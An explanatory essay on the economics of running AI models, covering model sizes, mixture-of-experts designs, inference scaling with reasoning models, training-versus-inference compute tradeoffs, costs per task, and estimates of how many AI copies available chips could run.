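Kimi K2.6 uses less than half as much arithmetic per token as Chinchilla, but its file is 14 times as large at the same precision. Moonshot AI designed it to run at 4 bits, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, but even at that precision it needs eight chips, while Chinchilla would need one. Its token yield is still three times the number of training tokens, because training and running the model both use only the active parameters.

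The extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model are useful mainly for storing knowledge. In Li's tests, total parameters were a better predictor than active parameters of how many obscure facts a model had stored. The design partly solves the problem with small over-trained models, because it needs little computation but can still store a lot of knowledge.

It is only cheap for a provider with many users, though. When chips serve a batch of requests, the tokens go to different experts, so the chips soon have to read nearly all the weights. Each of the 384 experts in a layer handles only about one token in 48, so a provider needs about 48 times as many simultaneous requests to keep the experts as busy as a dense model's parameters. The batch of 60 in the earlier dense example would become almost 2,900. A large company can easily get that many requests, but a researcher running a single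 copy can't and will leave most of the hardware idle.

Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* argues that, for large providers, most of the cost comes from the active parameters and the memory that each conversation takes up. Total parameters add little until the model becomes too large for the hardware, so developers should keep adding experts until that point. Moonshot AI has done so with its next model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses 16 of 896 experts, a slightly smaller fraction than before, according to Kimi's announcement. 36氪's *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026) reported the release of its weights in late July 2026. Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026) reports that other Chinese developers have also moved to models with a trillion parameters or more, while still competing hard on price.

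### How large the leading models are

The largest American AI companies stopped publishing the sizes of their best models after GPT-3 and PaLM, so only estimates are available for most frontier models. Erdil puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times the size of GPT-3. The leading models that followed were smaller. In December 2024, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

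These estimates are based on speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil used a model of chip performance to estimate how small GPT-4o would have to be for that speed and price to make business sense, and warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Open-weight models provide firmer evidence. Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size as Chinchilla, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of many tests.

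Erdil attributed the shrinking mainly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which made over-training worthwhile. Developers had also switched to DeepMind's rule and started distilling their models and training models that write long chains of reasoning, for which speed matters more. Since the switch to DeepMind's rule could only happen once, Erdil expected the shrinking to end, and gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4. He also gave a 60 percent chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold in three years.

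Later evidence suggests Erdil was right about the direction. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk told investors in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. In April 2026, he said models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters were in training. Grok 5 had not come out by early December, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

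Li's test of obscure facts offers another way to estimate model sizes when companies don't disclose anything. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models of known size and used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones. The method is crude, with a 90 percent range of about a factor of three in either direction, and a model that refuses to answer will look smaller than it is. A critique, *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, quotes headline figures of about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Li's paper now gives only ranges, which is wise because a factor of three either way puts GPT-5.5 anywhere from 3 to 29 trillion.

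Training compute provides a check on Li's estimates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses the disclosure, and in a reply Nesov lowered an estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion, with 60 training tokens per active parameter. If one parameter in eight is active, as Nesov assumes, the total is 3.6 trillion, well within Li's range for Opus 4.6.

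| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | | Erdil's figure |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 200 billion | | Estimate from speed and price |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 3 trillion | | Musk's statement |
| Claude Opus 4 models (2025–26) | 3.6 trillion | 450 billion | Nesov's guess |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Published |
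| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | | Published |

Total model sizes have passed GPT-4's again, but total size is a poor measure of how many copies a given set of chips can run. If Nesov's guess is right, an Opus 4 model takes more than six times as much arithmetic per token as Chinchilla, and Kimi K2.6 takes less than half as much. Nesov's figures also imply that Opus was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, which gives it a token yield of about 80 trillion, 19 times Chinchilla's.

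## Models that reason at length: fewer copies from the same chips?

Token yield is a count of tokens, and some tasks take far more than others. This hardly mattered to the forecasters of 2022 and 2023, because the models they knew mostly answered right away. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make these chains productive.

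OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of the model's scores on a difficult mathematics test. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reproduces the chart in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). The scores rose both as OpenAI did more reinforcement learning and as the finished model used more compute on each problem. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. According to Ord's reading, which Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes, using about 100 times as much compute per problem raised o1's score from roughly 20 percent to roughly 80 percent.

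Inference scaling means improving results by using more compute on each answer. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one.

### Cheap tokens and expensive answers

The cost of a task is the cost per token times the number of tokens. Suppose a developer replaces a dense model that answers in 1,000 tokens with one a tenth of the size that reasons for 100,000:

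| | Large model, short answer | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 7 billion |
| Operations per token | 140 billion | 14 billion |
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Operations per task | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Each token is ten times cheaper, but each task is ten times more expensive, so the same chips complete a tenth as many tasks.

Long reasoning can cancel the gains from over-training in the same way. Chinchilla's token yield of 4.2 trillion would cover 4.2 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Llama 3 8B has almost eleven times that yield, but a reasoning model with the same yield as Llama 3 8B could give only 450 million answers if each took 100,000 tokens.

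Long reasoning also takes more memory, so fewer copies fit on each chip. In the 16-billion-parameter design described earlier, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes up about 51 GB. An 80 GB chip could hold the weights and nearly 50 short conversations, but it would not have room for the weights and one chain this long.

The small model may now solve problems that the large one can't. Then the relevant comparison is with whatever else could solve them, such as a much larger model or a person.

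### One percent as many tasks

Ord compares two equally capable models, one that gets its ability from a larger pre-training run and the other from long reasoning. If the reasoning model needs 100 times as much compute per task, the training chips can run it on only 1 percent as many tasks. Steinhardt's 1.5 million copies at human speed would then do the work of 15,000.

Alternatively, the developer can run the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei expected copies to work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so these would be no faster than a person and possibly much slower. Either way, the copies do the same total amount of work per day.

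Ord also expects the first human-level systems to cost more to run. If their ability comes from pre-training, they may be much cheaper than human workers from the start, and their owner can spend the profits on chips to run more of them. If it comes from longer reasoning, each tenfold increase in compute per task can raise the cost up to tenfold, so human-level AI might for a time cost more than the people it could replace. Ord sees an advantage in this, because safety researchers could study the systems, and policymakers could see them demonstrated, before they transformed the economy. Stolen or published weights would also be somewhat less useful to anyone without the chips to run them.

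But the factor of 100 doesn't have to apply to every task. Ord points out that a user can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every task. If one task in twenty takes 100 times as much compute and the others take no more than before, total compute rises only about sixfold.

### Reasoning as a training expense

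The discussion so far assumes that the model uses the extra compute during deployment, on every task. A developer can also use long reasoning during training, by having a model reason at length to produce good answers and then training a model to give those answers directly. The developer then uses the extra compute only once, so the number of copies doesn't have to fall.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. Given a position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which gave much better moves but took much more computation. After 25,000 games played with this search, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. The improved network then made the search better, and the cycle repeated. Within three days the program won 100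 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network alone reached 3,055, which is professional strength. Training had therefore taught the network much of what search would find, but search still added more than 2,000 points. If long reasoning still improved a trained language model that much, its developer would probably find it worth paying for when the model is deployed.

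Ord cites reports that OpenAI used o1's output to train o3, and that xAI spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Doubling the training compute this way also doubles the token yield, from 3D to 6D, if D still counts only the pre-training tokens.

The risks are different when the extra compute goes into training. Ord worries that repeated rounds of reasoning and retraining could speed up progress toward human-level AI, and that a company could go through many rounds without anyone outside knowing. When Ord wrote in October 2025, no company had shown that the full cycle works for language models, and the gains might run out after a few rounds.

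### Twenty thousand experts

*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts numbers on a similar argument. Greenblatt wrote it when o3 was new, and imagined that about three years later AI would match top human experts at ten times their cost:

1. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches $15 million an hour after three years.
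2. A top expert costs $300 an hour, so an equally good AI costs $3,000. The budget pays for 5,000 of them at a time.
3. AIs work around the clock, about four hours for every hour a person works. The 5,000 AIs therefore do the work of 20,000 people.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed cost, which Greenblatt chose as an illustration. At a tenth of human cost, the same budget would buy the work of two million people. Greenblatt also notes that the developer might get more done by using less compute per task and completing more tasks.

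Greenblatt didn't expect the shortage to last. After roughly a year and a half of progress, GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps as capable, an improvement of about 20-fold per year. If AI speeds up research and efficiency improves 50-fold a year, the capacity to run 20,000 AI experts becomes the capacity to run a million in a year. In the comments on the post, Greenblatt suggested that the scarcity might last three months or less. That would require much faster progress, since even at 50-fold a year, the cost would take seven months to fall from ten times human cost to human cost.

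Greenblatt thinks even a short period of scarcity could matter. Once expert-level AI is cheap, a developer can pay the old price per task and get an AI considerably smarter than any expert. Large numbers of expert-level AIs would then arrive at the same time as a few superhuman ones.

Finnveden predicted in 2023 that large numbers of mediocre AIs would do the first important work, and later thought that reasoning models had mostly not refuted this, because a long chain of reasoning is still many steps that each take little compute and together are as useful as better thinking. People could probably still supervise such a chain, but it would be a bit harder than supervising many AIs working in parallel, because a supervisor may need to read the earlier steps to understand one from the middle.

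This answers a question about safety and doesn't change Ord's arithmetic. Finnveden's figure of 23 million tokens per second doesn't depend on how long the chains of reasoning are. Finnveden also didn't treat every stream of text as a human-level worker, so long chains are less of a problem for that estimate than for those that did.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

A developer with high running costs can respond by training a better model that needs less compute per task. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times as much training allows a tenth as much inference for the same quality, the developer can use 10 units on each, and the total falls from 101 to 20. With this tradeoff, no other split uses less compute, so developers should divide their compute about equally between training and inference.

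The best split changes if the exchange rate is different. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute by 10^α. Then the share of compute that should go to training is

α / (α + β)

For example, if using ten times as much compute for training cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, two thirds of the total should go to training. Either use should get more than ten times as much compute as the other only if the tradeoff between them is very lopsided.

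This weakens Ord's conclusion wherever more training is possible. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute on training and 10 on inference, and wants to add a new ability. Without more training, the ability would take 100 times as much inference compute, for a total of 1,010 units. With ten times as much training, each task would take only 10 times its original compute, and the total would be 200 units, with 100 for training and 100 for inference.

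How far can such trades go? Epoch AI uses estimates that Villalobos and Atkinson made in 2023 for several techniques. Each row gives the largest range over which they thought a developer could trade one kind of compute for the other without changing the quality:

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Over-training | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Removing unimportant parameters | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
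| Searching through moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

They had no figure for chains of reasoning, the technique that o1 relies on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives one for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70 percent, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or 14 times as many (the analysis gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times). But smaller models use less compute per token. If both groups were compute-optimal, the smaller models had about a third of the parameters, and reaching the same score took only four to five times as much inference compute.

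Exchange rates for reinforcement learning are more controversial. Ord estimated from the o1 chart that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference. Even at that rate, a developer following the formula would spend half as much on reinforcement learning as on inference. Ord worries that reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the training budget and has grown so large that developers can't afford many more tenfold increases.

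Epoch AI replies that the estimate comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis, and that better algorithms change the estimate. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one as compute was added.

### Dollars per task

Some early reasoning models were expensive to run. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. At that setting, o3 scored 88 percent, while the average worker on a crowdsourcing site scores 75 percent.

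For longer work, the evaluation organization METR measures an agent's time horizon, how long a person would need for tasks the agent completes half the time. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart of time horizons at different spending levels to work out what agents cost per hour of human work. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour.

The agents were cheapest on tasks well within their abilities, at $40 an hour for o3 and 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4. They cost much more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from o1's prices,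 so the OpenAI figures might be several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that an agent may use more compute either because it is doing a bigger job, which would also take a person longer, or because it is using more compute for a job of the same size. Only the second makes AI less competitive with people. According to the post, most progress in 2025 probably came from agents doing bigger jobs at a similar fraction of human cost, though the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad probably relied partly on much heavier spending.

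A more detailed analysis on Redwood Research's blog examined METR's individual tasks. When agents succeeded at tasks close to their time horizon, they typically cost about 3 percent as much as a person, and this share had not risen from one leading model to the next. Excluding every success that cost more than 1/32 of the human price hardly slowed progress, and time horizons still doubled about every three months.

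The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord divided the budget needed to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. That budget has to be large enough for tasks much longer than the horizon, because successes on those tasks help raise the horizon. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method gives a budget of more than $10. The individual costs are better evidence, but they are biased too, because they leave out failed attempts and agents may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Even if agents' true cost relative to engineers' were five times as high, agents would still be much cheaper on this kind of work.

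### Training the reasoning into cheaper models

After a model first achieves a result through long reasoning, the cost of matching that result also falls. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach that score, and in December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold because each of GPT-5.2's tokens was roughly three times as expensive.

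Developers can distill long reasoning into a smaller model, or train a model to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI estimates that such methods, together with cheaper hardware, cut the cost of a given level of ability by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found the same range. At that rate, Ord's factor of 100 would disappear in two to three years, and Greenblatt's factor of ten in 12 to 17 months. The real rate may be lower, since Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and are more brittle.

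Newer models also make good use of budgets that would have been wasted on older ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave leading models many more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. These are the average gains for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

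| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. In medicine, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The two software-related tests already had large budgets, so their small gains are weak evidence of how much reasoning the tasks need.

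McFadyen and colleagues also compared model generations on these tests and a set of hacking challenges, six benchmarks in all. Newer models used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve in four of the six. They could solve more tasks in all six, and in most the additional tasks were harder. So a developer can run more copies on tasks that older models could already do, but the hardest new tasks still take very large numbers of tokens.

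But spending more doesn't always help. METR (2026) reported in July on agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which programmers have competed for years. METR estimated that people make the training 1 percent faster for roughly every $2,500 of their labor. It then looked for the budget at which people would achieve as much as an agent, since the agent is the better buy only below that budget.

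For the agents METR tested, this budget was between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant improvements and then slowed down. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thought its setup was inefficient. But cheaper experiments would not have changed the result much, because the agents were running out of improvements they could find. METR compares this to picking apples when some are out of reach. More copies of the same agent can find only the same improvements, so a developer with 100 times as many copies would gain little on a problem like this.

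## Counts and costs of AI copies from 2024 to 2026

Amodei first predicted "millions of instances" in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, basing the number on the size of the training clusters that companies were planning for about 2027. The essay estimated that each instance would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, based on models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Amodei expected the speed to hold steady because better chips would offset the slowdown from larger models.

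This compares AI with people reading and writing, but people think faster than they write. A 500-word page in 20 seconds is 1,500 words per minute, only about four times the 380 words per minute that Steinhardt used for human thought. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats the prediction and pictures the result as a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He uses the 50 million as an illustration for thinking about national security and doesn't derive it.

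### Estimates for 2030

A November 2024 LessWrong post used several methods to estimate how many copies could run when AI can first do virtually anything a human professional can. Its writers thought the number would matter most if progress then stalled for a while, for example because governments intervened or a war cut off the supply of chips. Otherwise the first population would soon be out of date.

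Every method divides the available computing power by what one copy needs. The writers mostly assumed that a developer could run its model on as much computing power as it had used for training, and that training took 100 days. For 2030 they used the largest training run that Epoch AI thought the electricity supply would allow, about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations. The table gives their results for that year, and in every row except the brain row, a copy produces ten words per second.

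| Assumption about running costs | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Training compute is worth as many tokens as GPT-3's was | 7,800 |
| A copy needs as much computing power as a human brain, taken as 10¹⁵ operations per second | 22 million |
| The model has 100 times as many parameters as GPT-4 | 20 million |
| Each token costs as much as it did with GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

The writers found the first method the least convincing. It holds the token yield at GPT-3's level, so a 2030 model would train on no more text than GPT-3 did, even though Llama 3 had already trained on 50 times as much.

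Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from different assumptions about how fast larger models would run. The 20 million figure is based on DeepMind's rule, under which a model trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute should have 100 times as many parameters. An H100, the Nvidia chip that succeeded the A100, would then produce 2.56 tokens per second instead of 256. The 6.1 billion figure assumes that better algorithms would cancel out this slowdown. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had made the same assumption in June 2024, because GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had when it came out.

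The count also depends on how a copy is defined. If a copy only has to match a person's typing speed, the three estimates based on tokens rise more than elevenfold. If the model needs 1,000 tokens to get as far as a person does with one, 20 million copies do the work of 20,000 people. The writers settled on a range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, and thought the upper part more likely. Their average of 61 million, calculated after dropping the ten highest and ten lowest estimates, means little because it mixes different years and incompatible assumptions.

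### One training cluster or the world's chips

A commenter on the post objected to counting only the chips in one training cluster. The commenter argued that a company whose AI can do any remote job can outbid every other cloud customer, because it can turn rented computing power into income. If two companies have such an AI, they bid against each other, and the chips end up running human-level AI whoever wins. The same happens if the weights leak. In the commenter's view, the training cluster determines the number of copies only for the first few months, or if a government or company refuses to run the model on anyone else's hardware.

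The writers had expected competition to keep a developer from getting chips it had not built itself. A 2026 deal supports the commenter. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire data center, with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million operating worldwide. Using all the world's chips instead of only OpenAI's would therefore multiply the number of copies by about nine, which is much less than the difference between the methods in the table. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the worldwide total, so a lot of the rest could be rented.

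Counting a company's whole stock of chips, rather than only those needed for a single training run, can make a bigger difference. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan wrote in December that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its advertised speed. At 40 percent of that speed, about 29,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025, so an estimate based on one such training run would have left out about 97 percent of the company's chips.

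Wrong estimates of training compute also lead to wrong estimates of model size. Suppose an outsider believes that a model took 10²⁷ operations to train, close to the LessWrong post's projection for the largest run of 2026, when it really took 10²⁶. Under DeepMind's rule, the outsider will think the model is 3.2 times larger than it is and was trained on 3.2 times as much text. If the outsider also infers the size of the training cluster from the compute estimate, the estimate of how many copies the cluster can run will be 3.2 times too high. If the stock of chips is known, the estimate will be 3.2 times too low, because each copy seems to need more computing power than it does.

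### OpenAI's digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI based its estimate on the chips OpenAI used to serve its models, rather than on a training run. It estimated that these chips could support 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could already do, though the same article also contains a figure of 80 million.

The first step was to estimate how many tokens OpenAI generated per day, in two ways:

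- OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic speeds. If GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, each token took 100 to 600 billion operations. That gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens per day.
- ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, with a quarter added for business customers who connect their own software to the model, that comes to 20 trillion tokens.

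Epoch AI combined the two and got a median of 19 trillion tokens per day, or 220 million per second, which is about ten times Finnveden's 2023 lower bound for a human-level model. Epoch AI also compared its median with the 980 trillion tokens Google's models processed in July 2025, but this is a weak check because Google's number very likely includes the text its models read. If they read eight tokens for each one they wrote, they generated fewer than 4 trillion per day.

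The second step was to decide how many tokens make a day's work, and the 7 million and 80 million figures differ because they use different answers. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Results on METR's software tasks suggest that a GPT-5 token is worth less than a token of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, while a person thinks about 30,000 tokens in that time. At that rate, an eight-hour workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output corresponds to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI didn't rely on software alone because the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to match an hour of human work varies so much between tasks.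 In translation, for example, it needs far fewer tokens than a person would. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get the median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The 80 million figure is one input to the estimate of 7 million. Both figures should be quoted with the interval because it is so wide.

Epoch AI also tried the brain method, under which each worker needs 10¹⁵ operations per second and OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations per day would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its main estimate of 7 million, but it is about 70 times smaller. The brain method gives a lower number because GPT-5 uses far fewer operations than the brain is thought to use.

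OpenAI's figures work out to about 460 tokens per second for each H100, nearly twice what the LessWrong post assumed for GPT-4 and 180 times what it assumed for a 2030 model. So far, the cost per token has changed more as Aschenbrenner expected than as DeepMind's rule implies, but that could change if developers return to much larger models.

### The world's newest chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world could generate if Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell chips all ran Kimi K2.6. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The often-quoted result of 20 billion tokens per second applies only to short requests. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Epoch AI's numbers, assuming that a copy thinks at 380 words per minute.

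| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies at human speed | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 710 million | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 59 million | 65 billion |

The longer inputs are typical of agents, which work through large collections of files or code. Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, mostly because more of the computation goes into reading input. The total number of tokens read and written falls less than threefold, because each token is compared with a much longer text and each conversation takes up more memory. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but a provider can avoid some rereading by keeping an agent's intermediate results from one step to the next, so the output in the last row is probably too low for agents run this way.

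Epoch AI first calculated the output from the chips' specifications. A group of 72 chips can read Kimi's 500 GB of weights in less than a millisecond. With 8,000-token inputs, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 870 simultaneous users. Epoch AI then compared the calculation with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The chips reached 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their advertised memory speed. Correcting for these lower speeds cut the estimated output of each group by more than a third.

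The result may still be optimistic. It amounts to about 5,600 output tokens per second for each chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*, a page of test results from a chip research firm, reports 3,449 tokens per second on a Blackwell chip with the same mix of input and output, of which only about 380 per second are output. SemiAnalysis served each user faster, at 50 tokens per second instead of 35, and Epoch AI notes that the available tests used much smaller groups of chips than its estimate assumes. These differences help explain the gap, but it is large, at nearly 15-fold.

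*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) estimates how many AI agents could be running at the end of 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make, so Li and Bye started from projected shipments of this memory for 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many chips those shipments could supply and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They define an agent as one model session running continuously, which supplies 168 hours of work a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees.

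Li and Bye found that the chips could run about 33 to 167 million agents using today's most capable models, which would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, equal in hours to 8 billion employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as the upper bound. These estimates compare only hours and don't adjust for how much an agent gets done in an hour, which can be much more or much less than a person does.

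### Cheaper answers and larger bills

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. That is somewhat faster than the 5- to 10-fold per year that Gundlach and colleagues had found. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents.

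The cost of matching a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold per year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins, which don't let the same chips run more copies.

Spending, by contrast, has risen. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. According to Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

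Both trends can continue because people use more of last year's quality as it becomes cheap, while those with hard problems move on to the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold per year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A company whose budget quadruples while prices fall 13-fold could buy 52 times as much of last year's performance. If it spends most of the money on the newest model instead, it gets far fewer copies, but they can do things that last year's model couldn't do at any price.

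Kimi K2.6, a model at the cheap end of the market, costs between 14 and 21 cents per million tokens read or written at SemiAnalysis's chip rental prices. If a day of human thought is 240,000 tokens written, with eight tokens read for each, it would cost 30 to 45 cents. The $2,400 that OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day would pay for more than 5,000 such days. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since list prices include a profit and the researchers presumably use much better models, but it shows how much the number of copies depends on the choice of model.

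Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two doubts about the 13-fold figure. One pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the price cuts. Another argued that test scores leave out the failed attempts, checking, and human approval that finished work involves, and expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly. Both doubts are reasonable, and Roodman and Bye call tests an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

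Chips are also becoming scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold per year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. If demand keeps growing faster than capacity, large models will become more expensive to use and most people will use smaller ones, which are improving quickly. Li and Bye think there might instead be too little paying work for all the agents. If only a fifth of the chips in their forecast earned money at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion per year, but the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing at its recent rate.

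### Busy chips and missing skills

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million copies is based on tokens that OpenAI was already generating for customers, so OpenAI would have had to turn those customers away to use all the copies for something else. About 44 percent of its chips ran models for users. Switching the rest to this use would have raised the number of copies to about 16 million, but it would have stopped all training and experiments.

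This matters most for AI research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI puts the staff of all the frontier laboratories at about 10,000. One percent of OpenAI's digital workers would be about 70,000 researchers, and customers would hardly notice losing them. But 70,000 researchers would want to run many more experiments than 10,000 do, on chips that the company already uses for training. None of the counts allow for the chips these experiments would need. Companies have mostly kept private how they divide their chips, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report it and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own division.

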